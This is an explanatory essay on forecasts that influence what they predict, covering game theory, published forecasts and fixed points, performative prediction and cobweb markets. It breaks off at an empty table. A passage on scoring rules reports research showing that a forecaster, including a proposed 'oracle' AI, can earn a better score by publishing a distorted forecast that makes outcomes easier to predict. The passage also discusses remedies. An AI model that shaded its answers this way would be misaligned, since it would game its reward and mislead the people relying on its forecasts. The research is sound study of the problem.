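# Predicting agents who are predicting you: inductive inference, self-reference and feedback

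## What separates an agent from a particle

In mutual prediction, several agents each act on a forecast of what the others will do. An agent is anything that chooses its actions for the results it expects, such as a person, a firm or a learning program. Drivers choosing a road, traders, and bidders at an auction all predict one another in this way. Game theorists, economists, logicians and physicists have all worked on mutual prediction, and they share the difficulty that a forecast about a forecaster can change what that forecaster does.

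In most of physics, predicting what something will do doesn't change what it does. A gas particle's next position follows from its present position and velocity, the forces on it and a law of motion, so its path is the same whether someone predicts it rightly, wrongly or not at all. By contrast, a driver's choice between two roads depends on where she expects the other drivers to go.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Volatile Decision Dynamics* (Helbing, Schönhof and Kern, 2018), nine people chose repeatedly between two routes, each of which paid less the more people took it. With n₁ people on route 1, each of them earned 34 − 4n₁. With n₂ people on route 2, each earned 28 − 6n₂. A player who expects five of the other eight on route 1 and three on route 2 should take route 1, because she would earn 34 − 24 = 10 there and 28 − 24 = 4 on route 2. If she expects six and two instead, she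 should take route 2, because she would earn 28 − 18 = 10 there and 34 − 28 = 6 on route 1. Changing her expectation about one other person reverses her best choice, even though the payoff rules are the same.

De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, draw the same distinction between a market and a magnet. A spin, one of the tiny magnets that make up a magnetic material, depends at most on past states of the system, whereas agents' choices also depend on what they expect of future states. In *Complexity and the Economy*, the economist Arthur (1999) compares human agents with the ions in a spin glass, a disordered magnet. Each ion reacts to the local magnetic field that its neighbours create, and they react in turn. Ions and investors both respond to a pattern they jointly create, so mutual influence cannot distinguish agents from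 particles. An investor differs from an ion in responding to the results she thinks her possible actions would have, which Arthur regards as a layer of complication that the natural sciences do not have.

### Forecasts from experience

The nine players did not know the payoff formulas, so they had to infer inductively, from experience, what the routes paid and what the others were likely to do. An inductive inference rule takes a history (everything observed so far) and returns a forecast (a stated value or probability for something not yet observed). "Expect whatever happened last time" is a crude example. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) poses the problem as predicting the symbol xₜ from the sequence x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁. This formulation loses little generality, since anything a computer can store is a string of bits.

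Bayesian inference is a more careful one. The forecaster starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible history, and with a prior, the probabilities she gives to the hypotheses before she has any data. After observing data x she revises the probability of each hypothesis H by Bayes' rule:

P(H | x) = P(x | H) · P(H) / P(x)

Here P(x), the Bayesian mixture, is the sum of P(x | H) · P(H) over all the hypotheses on the list. The forecaster predicts the next symbol by averaging the hypotheses' forecasts, weighting each by the revised probability of its hypothesis.

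Suppose coins appear one at a time, each showing heads or tails. Hypothesis A gives heads a probability of 3/4 every time, and hypothesis B gives it 1/4. With a prior of 1/2 on each, the forecast for heads is 1/2. If the first coin shows heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to (3/4 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 3/4 and lowers that of B to 1/4. The forecast for heads on the next coin rises to 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625.

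How well the mixture predicts depends heavily on which hypotheses are on the list. A hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever happens, which Leike notes is bad if the hypothesis is true. If every hypothesis on the list has a positive prior, the mixture gives each history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one of them gives it (a half, in the example), so there is a limit to how far it can fall behind the best of them. Ray Solomonoff extended this to a mixture over all computable hypotheses. It includes every program for a universal computer and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter explanations get more weight. Leike treats this mixture as a gold standard for learning, though no program can compute its forecasts exactly.

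The arithmetic is the same whatever produces the coins. If a machine with a fixed bias produces them, 0.625 is a sensible forecast, and more data will improve it. But if a person chooses which side to show and gains by surprising the forecaster, a forecast that leans towards heads gives that person a reason to show tails. Leike's analysis of sequence prediction assumes that the data come from some source in a known class of candidates. A biased machine fits easily into such a class, but it is much less obvious that an opponent who is predicting the forecaster does.

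### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game with this feature. Two players, Even and Odd, each choose a side of a coin in secret and then reveal their choices at the same time. Even wins Odd's coin if the sides match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. Even's payoff is listed first in the table.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
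| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, for every possible history. In a single round there is no history, so a strategy is a side of the coin or a probability of showing heads. A strategy that leaves the choice to chance is a mixed strategy. A best response is a strategy that maximises an agent's expected payoff given its beliefs about the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, each a best response to the others.

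If Odd shows heads with probability q, Even expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. In an equilibrium with q above 1/2, Even would therefore always show heads. But Odd's best response to that is always to show tails, which makes q zero, a contradiction. The same argument with heads and tails exchanged rules out q below 1/2, so q must be 1/2, which leaves Even indifferent. Even must also show heads half the time, because otherwise Odd would strictly prefer one side and would not mix. Each player's expected payoff is then zero.

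People are poor at playing randomly. In repeated laboratory play they switch sides too often, and a skilled opponent can use the pattern to guess their next move correctly more than half the time. Inductive inference works against such a player, but not against one who chooses each side at random with equal probability, because that player's past moves don't help predict the next one.

Suppose Even's payoff for matching on heads rises from 1 to 7 and Odd's payoffs stay the same. In equilibrium, Even still shows heads half the time despite the larger prize, but Odd now shows heads only one time in five. This is because Even must remain indifferent between heads and tails. If Odd shows heads with probability q, that requires 7q − (1 − q) = 1 − 2q, which gives q = 1/5. A force on a particle moves that particle, whereas a larger prize for Even changes Odd's behaviour, because Odd takes account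 of what the prize would tempt Even to do.

Some equilibria don't require anyone to choose at random, but people who learn as they play may still not reach them and stay there. In the route experiment, everyone earns 10 when six people take route 1 and three take route 2. A player who left route 1 would earn 4, and one who left route 2 would earn 6, so everyone could foresee this split and no one would gain by switching. Helbing and colleagues found that players kept switching after they reached it, apparently in pursuit of above-average payoffs, though the periods without switching grew longer as the sessions went on.

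### Self-reference and non-anticipation

Two separate difficulties are at work in these games.

A prediction is self-referential when the thing predicted depends on the prediction or on the predictor. This can happen even if nobody announces the prediction. Odd can work out what Even is likely to expect, and a driver who expects a clear road drives onto it and makes it less clear. Shared news strengthens the effect. According to *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010), if all drivers receive the same report of a traffic jam, more of them are likely to divert than the best division of traffic requires.

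In *The Open Universe*, the philosopher Ismael notes that self-reference seldom comes up in everyday physics because physicists are usually modelling some other system. In *Author Response to Commentaries*, her reply to critics, she uses "interference" for cases where a fact cannot be settled independently of the act of representing it. One of her examples is an election forecast that sways voters. An extreme example is a program that takes a prediction of its own output and outputs the opposite.

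Non-anticipation is the requirement that what an agent does at a given time depends only on what it has observed by then. The agent must act on the future while knowing only the past. In symbols, the action at time t is

aₜ = σ(h₍<t₎)

where σ is the agent's strategy and h₍<t₎ is the history before t, all that the agent has done and observed up to that point. Put differently, if two possible courses of events agree until t, the agent acts in the same way at t in both of them, however much they differ afterwards.

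The mathematics of pursuit and control uses a continuous-time version. *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) defines a nonanticipative strategy as a function from the opponent's whole course of play to one's own, such that if two courses of play agree up to time s, the replies to them also agree up to s. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) imposes the same condition on a controller and its adversary. The condition is slightly permissive, since the reply at time s may depend on the opponent's move at s. In matching pennies, this would let Even copy each coin as it appeared and win every round. If Odd could also respond to Even's current coin, the two strategies would be incompatible, because Even's would require the coins to match and Odd's would require them to differ.

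*Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) uses a delay to remove the problem. It divides time into intervals, and each player's moves in one interval depend only on play in earlier ones. Any two such strategies then determine a definite course of play, since the opening moves fix what each player does in the next interval, and so on to the end. The formula above already includes this delay because its history stops short of t.

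A race-car game in *Differential Hybrid Games* helps distinguish the two difficulties. A car starts 9 units short of a mark and can travel at any speed from 1 to 2 units a second. An opponent stops the game at some time between 4 and 8 seconds, and the driver wins if the car is then less than 1 unit from the mark. If the opponent must declare the stopping time in advance, the driver always wins. For a stop at 6 seconds, for example, she drives at 1.5 units a second.

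If the opponent instead writes down the stopping time beforehand and seals it in an envelope, the driver faces only non-anticipation. She has to pick a speed without knowing the stopping time, but she can still sometimes win. A steady 1.5 units a second succeeds for any stop between about 5.3 and 6.7 seconds.

In the paper's own version, the opponent watches the car before deciding when to stop the game. If the car is not yet within 1 unit of the mark at 4.1 seconds, the opponent stops the game then. If it is, the opponent waits until 7 seconds. The car cannot go slower than 1 unit a second, so by then it has covered at least another 2.9 units and overshot the mark. The stopping time the driver needs to guess now depends on how she drives, and she loses however she drives, even if she learns the opponent's rule.

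"Non-anticipation" is also used more loosely to mean that agents fail to foresee one another's actions, as when everyone leaves a crowded road for the same empty one. This looser sense describes how well people forecast, while the formal condition limits what information a forecast may use. Even an agent that never made an avoidable mistake would have to meet the formal condition.

A particle's motion at any moment depends on nothing that happens later, and an agent's choices are restricted in the same way. The restriction makes no difference to the particle, because its motion requires no forecast and knowledge of the future could not improve it. But an agent can do much worse than it would if it knew the future. In the original matching pennies, knowing Odd's coin in advance would raise Even's expected payoff from 0 to 1 in every round.

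An agent acts on an expectation about the future, but that expectation exists in the present and comes from the past. De Martino and Marsili therefore go too far, if taken literally, when they suggest that such expectations may give the dynamics of a crowd a "non-causal component". They mostly study agents they call inductive, whose expectations adjust with experience, and for these the whole chain runs forward in time, from history to forecast to action. An outside observer who knew every agent's rule and could compute it could treat these agents almost as particles with a memory, and run the crowd forward much as one simulates a gas. An agent inside the crowd has a harder problem, because it needs to forecast others whose rules contain forecasts of it.

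Agents are as subject to causes as particles are, but a forecast is one of the causes of what an agent does. When an agent forecasts what other forecasters will do, it has to work from the past alone, even though its forecast will help produce the future it describes. How the outcome responds to the forecast determines whether this makes prediction harder or sometimes impossible.

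## When a published forecast changes the outcome

The feedback map is the function F that gives the outcome, F(p), when people believe a forecast p or act on it. The map is flat for a gas particle, since forecasts don't affect the particle. A forecast p comes true when F(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of F.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used a bank run to illustrate the self-fulfilling prophecy. A rumour spreads that a bank is in trouble. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw hers first, and enough withdrawals will break a bank that was sound when the rumour began. A forecast can also defeat itself. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) gives an example from the philosopher Roger Buck, in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe him and put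 some of their land to other uses, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect most others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they expect to be crowded. F rises with p in a crowd of trackers and falls with p in a crowd of hermits.

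Because forecasts can be self-defeating, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. If the wheat economist publishes a price corrected for the growers' reaction, the growers react to the corrected price too, so that forecast also fails, as does the next correction.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a public forecast can be correct despite this regress. They assumed that the forecaster could predict correctly in private, and asked whether publishing the forecast must make it wrong. Their proof requires that the quantity lie between a lowest value k and a highest value K, and that F be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one forecast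 that comes true once people act on it. Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to election forecasts that year.

For a single quantity the proof is short. Let g(p) = F(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast.

1. At the lowest forecast, F(k) cannot be below k, so g(k) ≥ 0.
2. At the highest forecast, F(K) cannot be above K, so g(K) ≤ 0.
3. Since g is continuous, it cannot get from the first value to the second without equalling zero somewhere. At that point F(p) = p.

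The curve of F starts on or above the diagonal line where outcome equals forecast and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line. Brouwer's theorem extends the result to several quantities at once, where this crossing argument no longer works.

Suppose a candidate would win 40% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so if a pollster publishes a forecast p, the candidate's share becomes F(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Publishing 0.40 gives the candidate 0.44, publishing 0.44 gives 0.464, and publishing 0.464 gives about 0.478. These figures approach the fixed point, 0.5, and a forecast of 0.5 comes true.

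The numbers are only an illustration. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, distinguishes a bandwagon effect, in which polls draw voters to the leading party, from an underdog effect, in which polls draw voters to a trailing one. It reports that researchers disagree about the strength of both. An underdog effect would give F a negative slope. The table shows what happens under three different maps when each new forecast is the outcome that the previous forecast would have produced.

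| Feedback map | Slope | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.6p | 0.6 | 0.40, 0.44, 0.464, 0.478, … |
| 0.8 − 0.6p | −0.6 | 0.40, 0.56, 0.464, 0.522, … |
| 1.25 − 1.5p, kept between 0 and 1 | −1.5 | 0.40, 0.65, 0.275, 0.8375, 0, 1, 0, 1, … |

All three maps have a fixed point at 0.5. On a straight line, each correction multiplies the gap between the forecast and the fixed point by the slope. With a slope of 0.6, the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.06 and then to 0.036. With −0.6, it shrinks at the same rate but changes sign each time. With −1.5, it grows until the forecasts swing between 0 and 1. A curved F behaves the same way near a fixed point, so forecasts that start nearby converge to it if the slope there is between −1 and 1 and move away if it is steeper. If a change in the forecast never changes F by more than a fixed fraction of that change, and the fraction is below one, then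 by Banach's fixed-point theorem F has exactly one fixed point and repeated corrections converge to it from any starting value.

Brouwer's theorem, by contrast, doesn't require corrections to converge. Buck thought it did, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. A pollster who knows F can solve p = 1.25 − 1.5p, publish 0.5 and be right the first time, even though she would never reach that number by trial and error.

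An S-shaped F can cross the diagonal several times. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a bank run, where

F(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so repeated corrections bring a nearby forecast closer to either of these points. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so corrections move a nearby forecast further away. The newspaper could truthfully publish a 10% or a 90% chance of a run. It can't choose between them on accuracy, but its choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

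### Jumps, unknown reactions and partial belief

The proof is sound, so critics have attacked its assumptions. Aubert objected in 1982 that vote shares are not continuous. Harel points out that with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only 11 values. Øfsti and Østerberg added that newspapers round their forecasts and readers round them further, so voters don't respond to every small difference.

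Counting votes in whole numbers adds little error to the forecast in a large electorate. If F never differs from some continuous map by more than e, a fixed point of that map is a forecast that misses the outcome by at most e. With a million voters, rounding to the nearest whole vote makes e half a millionth.

Larger jumps are more serious. Henshel's 1995 example is a shop that charges $39.99 because many customers balk at $40, so demand falls abruptly at that price. He suggested that the 1954 theorem might be correct but apply to no real cases. However, a jump removes the fixed point only if F drops from above the diagonal to below it. If F only rises, as in a bank run, it has a fixed point even if it jumps. Henshel's objection therefore matters most for self-defeating forecasts, above all where people want the forecast to fail. Jumps are not the only obstacle. Jordan (1980), in *On the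 predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster also has to know F to solve for its fixed point. Palacio-Vera notes that this includes knowing how much people will believe her, since partial belief changes F and therefore the correct forecast. He imagines a crowd of trackers who will produce an outcome of only half the figure she announces. If she publishes 7/8, the outcome is 7/16, and she can privately know this even though her published forecast is wrong.

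Grunberg and Modigliani replied that a correct private forecast already requires the forecaster to know how people form expectations and act on them, so she can also work out how they will react to a public forecast. This is reasonable if publication only changes the figures people put into familiar decisions, but weaker if it prompts them to do something new. In Harel's example, a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and an engineer who believes the prediction invents a way to stop it. Nobody could have included the invention in F beforehand. Harel accepts that inventions are unpredictable with or without a published forecast, but a forecast can prompt inventions that would otherwise be very unlikely.

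Palacio-Vera has a different answer, which applies when people learn from their errors. In his model, each person replaces an expectation Z with Z + α(Y − Z), where Y is what happened and α is the fraction of the error that she corrects. If everyone is a hermit and α = 1, the crowd keeps overshooting forever. If α is less than 1, the swings die down and the crowd settles at a level that doesn't depend on its initial expectations. A forecast of that level eventually comes true, even if people only half believed it and the forecaster didn't know how much they would believe it. This answer fails for a crowd of only trackers, because their initial expectations determine where they settle.

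### Performative prediction

Brouwer's theorem can show that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. A forecaster who doesn't know F can publish a forecast, see what happens and revise it, much as engineers retrain a machine-learning model on new data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) identified conditions under which such retraining converges. They call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. For example, a bank that judges an applicant likely to default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

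In their framework the forecaster chooses the parameters θ of a predictive model, and a distribution map D takes the place of F. D(θ) is the probability distribution of the data that result when people make decisions using model θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. A model θₛ is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that it generates itself:

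θₛ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θₛ).

Retraining on those data would return the same model, so a stable model is the counterpart of a fixed point. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model faces the data that it would itself generate:

θₒ minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. The coin has a label X, which is +1 or −1. A model with parameter θ gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

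If μ and ε are both 0.2 and the label is +1, the stable model forecasts 0.75, which matches the true probability. If the optimal model is used instead, it forecasts 0.833 and the true probability becomes 0.767. The optimal model still has a lower expected squared error (0.183 versus 0.1875) because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

Three constants determine whether retraining converges:

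- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. Changing the parameters by a distance d changes the distribution by at most εd. The measure of change is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or in the data point.
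- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. As a function of θ, the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola γθ²/2.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a forecast of one number with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, the same as the condition on the slope of F. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that exact convergence takes infinitely many rounds, so engineers stop when the updates become small enough.

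Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge even if the feedback is very weak. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. If y is even slightly positive, the best parameter is −1. This makes y negative, so the best parameter becomes +1, and the model alternates between the two forever. When the loss is strongly convex, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. If feedback is weak, it is then fairly safe to accept a stable model instead of seeking an optimal one.

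Recent work drops most of these conditions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) assumes only that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts affect outcomes but not the features on which the forecaster bases them. F can be unknown and discontinuous. The method starts from an existing learning algorithm that keeps its forecasts calibrated even if an adversary picks the outcomes, meaning that events given probability p occur about a fraction p of the time. This guarantee therefore also holds when people react to the forecasts. After n observations, the method turns the algorithm's output into a single predictor that may choose its forecasts partly at random, with a calibration error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This provides a way to find forecasts that are right on average, but not an exact fixed point every time.

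*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similarly general result for stability. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If average regret per round tends to zero, the algorithm converges to performative stability for any distribution map. Some maps have no single stable model, and for those only a random mixture of models can be stable.

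Calibration is a weak standard for a forecaster who can influence events. Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, with the largest expected error of any predictor under comparison. In the bank-run map, which is a mild example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.6 are both exactly right, but their expected squared errors are 0.09 and 0.24.

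### Paying for honest forecasts

A scoring rule scores a forecaster on her forecast and what then happens. It is proper if she maximises her expected score by reporring her true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier rule is strictly proper. It penalises her by (p − y)², where p is the probability she reports and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The guarantee that reporting her true belief is best depends on the assumption that she cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a 1956 paper by McCarthy states this assumption explicitly.

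Suppose instead that F(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p gives the probability that a candidate wins once a forecaster has published p. Her expected Brier penalty is

F(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − F(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

The only honest forecast is 0.5, and its expected penalty of 0.25 is the largest of any forecast. If she announces that the candidate is certain to win, the true probability is 0.8 and her expected penalty is 0.20. Announcing certain defeat gives the same expected penalty. Either extreme forecast misses the true probability by 0.2, but it also makes the result easier to predict, which lowers her expected penalty by more than the error raises it.

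Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had already shown that strictly proper rules can reward this kind of manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every strictly proper rule, there is some F for which the highest-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even though F has exactly one fixed point and feedback weak enough for corrections to converge. They also show that if F is drawn at random from a wide class of smooth maps, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless that forecast assigns some outcome a probability of zero.

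In a simulation of 948 random linear maps with five possible outcomes under the Brier rule, the best-scoring forecast was an average Euclidean distance of 0.100 from the true distribution. The maps were toy models, not estimated from real forecasts.

When an event has two possible outcomes and there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast can affect their probabilities, some proper scoring rules bring the best-paid forecast as close to the truth as desired. But these rules must penalize some errors far more than others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and only a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best-paid forecast is arbitrarily accurate.

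Oesterheld and colleagues were partly concerned with proposals for "oracle" AI systems, which would only answer questions. Their preferred remedy is to change what such a system optimises. The system chooses the forecast that scores best against the current distribution of outcomes, treating that distribution as fixed, then chooses again after the distribution has responded. If this process settles, it settles at a fixed point. The system has no incentive to choose one fixed point over another, though the starting forecast may determine which one it reaches.

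### Reflexivity, performativity or reactivity

Philosophers have argued about this phenomenon under several names. Buck wrote of reflexive predictions in 1963, and ten years later Romanos defined a prediction as reflexive if the way someone words or spreads it helps make it true or false. Harel thinks this definition is too broad. He imagines a scholar who predicts how many articles will appear in a group of open journals. The forecast would have been one too high, but the scholar publishes it as an article in one of those journals, which makes it true. It is reflexive by Romanos's definition, although nobody believed it or reacted to it. Harel prefers the term "reactivity" because he considers the agents' reaction to a belief essential. Researchers also use that term for people changing their behaviour because they are being observed in a study.

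The feedback map F makes the disagreement clearer. In the journal example, publication adds one article whatever number the scholar predicts, so F is flat. Romanos compares the outcome after publication with what would have happened without it, whereas Harel requires people to respond to what the forecast says. Regress and multiple fixed points arise only when people respond in this way, because both require F to vary with p. Perdomo and colleagues use "performative" for any influence of a prediction on its target, whether or not beliefs are involved. If a program set interest rates from its own default forecasts, they could describe the effect with D. For Harel, it would matter whether the program was an agent with beliefs, and he allows that an advanced AI system could be one.

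The definition also affects how scientists test for the phenomenon. Buck's definition requires them to judge what would have happened if the forecast had stayed private. Harel instead compares two forecasts from one theory, an earlier one that came true and a later one that failed after people had come to believe it. Scientists can check both against the record. But Harel also requires that people's reaction was enough to cause the failure, and scientists can't establish that from the successes and failures alone, because other conditions may have changed between the two forecasts.

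Finally, the definitions differ on whether the phenomenon belongs to the social sciences. Buck's conditions mention "social actors", so they place it there by definition. Harel's require only agents. His asteroid forecast comes from physics, but the engineer believed the forecast and reacted to it.

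## Markets in which many forecasts set one price

In most markets, people such as farmers and traders forecast the price privately instead of all reacting to one published forecast. They act on their forecasts, and their actions together set the price. The feedback map F then gives the price as a function of the average forecast, which no single person controls.

### The cobweb market

Farmers have to decide how much to plant months before they know what the crop will sell for. If it can't be stored, they must sell the whole harvest at whatever price buyers will pay. Suppose buyers take 150 − p thousand sacks at a price of p euros, and farmers grow 1.5 thousand sacks for every euro of the price they expect, pᵉ. The price that clears the harvest is then

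p = 150 − 1.5pᵉ.

Farmers who expect €50 grow 75 thousand sacks, which sell at €75. If they expect €75 the next year, they grow 112.5 thousand sacks and the price drops to €37.50. If they expect €37.50 the year after, they grow so little that the price rises to €93.75. Economists call expecting last year's price again "naive expectations". A plot of these quantities against prices looks like a cobweb, which gave the model its name. *Cobweb theory market stability and price expectations* lists Jan Tinbergen and Henry Schultz, both writing in 1930, among the early contributors.

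The fixed point is €60, but naive expectations do not converge to it because the slope of F, −1.5, is too steep. More generally, if supply rises by γ for each euro of expected price and demand falls by β for each euro of actual price, the slope of F is −γ/β. Naive expectations converge to the fixed point only if γ is smaller than β, meaning that farmers respond less to price than buyers do.

Naive farmers make regular errors. Whenever they expect a price above €60, they get one below it, and vice versa. Schultz noted that farmers would keep doing this only if they never learned from experience, a possibility he did not rule out.

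### Muth's rational expectations

Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, argued that economic models assumed too little rationality. He proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and called such expectations "rational". In the example, theory predicts a price of 150 − 1.5pᵉ, apart from the unforeseeable effects of weather. Setting the expectation equal to the prediction gives pᵉ = 150 − 1.5pᵉ, so pᵉ = 60. The rational expectation is therefore a fixed point of F, and it is the only one because F is a falling straight line.

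This is like Grunberg and Modigliani's public forecast, except that no one publishes it. Muth drew the connection himself. If firms already expect the fixed point, a public forecast of it has no substantial effect unless the forecaster has inside information.

Muth's hypothesis of rational expectations requires only that firms' average forecast be right, given the information available. He did not claim that business owners' calculations resemble the model's equations, or that firms forecast perfectly or agree with one another. Individual errors do little harm as long as they are not strongly correlated. Muth expected the average to be right because an economist with a much better forecast could profit from it, by storing goods, running a firm or selling the forecast, until the advantage disappeared.

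Economists now usually define rational expectations more strongly, as forecasts that use the true probabilities generated by the model the agents are part of. To calculate such a forecast from scratch, a farmer would need to know β, γ and the odds of bad weather, and also that the other farmers were forecasting in the same way.

Muth cited a study that found farmers' average forecasts considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation. He also cited surveys that found firms' forecasts moved in the same direction as prices but by less. Naive cobweb forecasts would move in the opposite direction. Under rational expectations, the price equals the forecast plus an unforeseen shock, so forecasts should vary less than prices, as the surveys found. The cobweb model also implies that prices peak about every two production periods, but observed cycles in hog prices were longer. Muth pointed out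 that random shocks alone can produce fairly regular cycles, but he warned against drawing strong conclusions from the length of cycles.

He also showed that a forecast made only from past prices can be rational. If each shock to supply is permanent, such as a new farming technique, the best forecast changes by a fraction β/(β + γ) of the last error. Palacio-Vera's learners make this kind of partial correction. With β = 1 and γ = 1.5, the right fraction is 0.4. A farmer who corrects by a different fraction out of habit is using the right form of rule with the wrong fraction.

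### Learning from prices that learners help to set

Rational expectations describe the forecasts farmers should end up making, but not how they learn to make them. Models of adaptive learning treat the farmers as statisticians who estimate a rule from past data and keep updating it.

Suppose the price also depends on winter rainfall w, which farmers observe before planting:

p = μ + s·pᵉ + δw + noise

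Here s is the slope of F, and μ and δ are constants that the farmers don't know. Learning proceeds as follows:

1. Farmers assume that p = a + bw, and estimate a and b from past prices and rainfall by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error.
2. They forecast pᵉ = a + bw and plant accordingly.
3. Their planting makes the price (μ + sa) + (δ + sb)w + noise. The true intercept is now μ + sa, and the true effect of rainfall is δ + sb.
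4. They add the new price to their data and estimate again.

The relation the farmers are estimating shifts whenever they revise their estimates, whereas ordinary statistical methods assume it stays fixed. The old prices in their records also reflect beliefs they no longer hold. Their estimates are correct only when a = μ/(1 − s) and b = δ/(1 − s), which is the rational expectations solution.

Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent, and later George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja, worked out when this process converges. After many years, one more observation barely changes the estimates, so the noise averages out and each estimate drifts from what farmers believe towards what their beliefs have made true. For the intercept, the drift is

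da/dτ = (μ + sa) − a = μ − (1 − s)a,

where τ is a measure of time that slows down as the data accumulate. A solution is expectationally stable if beliefs that follow this drift return to it after a small disturbance. Writing x for the gap between a and its rational value μ/(1 − s), the equation becomes dx/dτ = −(1 − s)x, so the gap after time τ is x(0)·e^(−(1 − s)τ). It shrinks if s is less than 1 and grows if s is greater than 1. The same calculation applies to b, so in a linear market the condition for expectational stability is s < 1.

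Naive expectations converge only under the stricter condition that s lies between −1 and 1. In a cobweb market s is negative, so least-squares learning converges however strongly farmers respond to price. In the wheat example, with no rainfall effect, least squares means forecasting the average of past prices. If the initial expectation of €50 counts as one observation, the forecasts are 50, 62.50, 60.42 and 60.16, compared with naive forecasts of 50, 75, 37.50 and 93.75. Averaging makes each correction smaller than the last, so the farmers stop overshooting.

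### Forecasting prices in the laboratory

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants only predict prices, and a computer works out the trades their predictions imply. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues used one to compare two markets that differ only in whether a higher average forecast raises or lowers the price (*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, 2009). They had described the experiment earlier in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004) and in a 2006 working paper with the same title as the 2009 article.

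In February 2003, 78 people, mostly students at the University of Amsterdam, took part in groups of six. Each group forecast the next price in its own market for 50 periods. With p̄ᵉ as the group's mean forecast, the computer set the price by one of two rules:

- Negative feedback, in six markets: p = (20/21)(123 − p̄ᵉ) + noise
- Positive feedback, in seven markets: p = (20/21)(3 + p̄ᵉ) + noise

The negative rule represents a cobweb market. The positive rule represents an asset market, such as one for shares, where traders who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. Both rules have a fixed point of 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5.

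Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not anyone else's. They read a description of how supply and demand worked in their market but didn't see the equations. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, worth half a euro. The reward fell with the square of the error and reached zero at an error of 7. Participants earned an average of about 22 euros in roughly 90 minutes.

Suppose everyone starts by forecasting 50 and then forecasts the last price. Leaving out the noise, the two markets would develop like this:

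| | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
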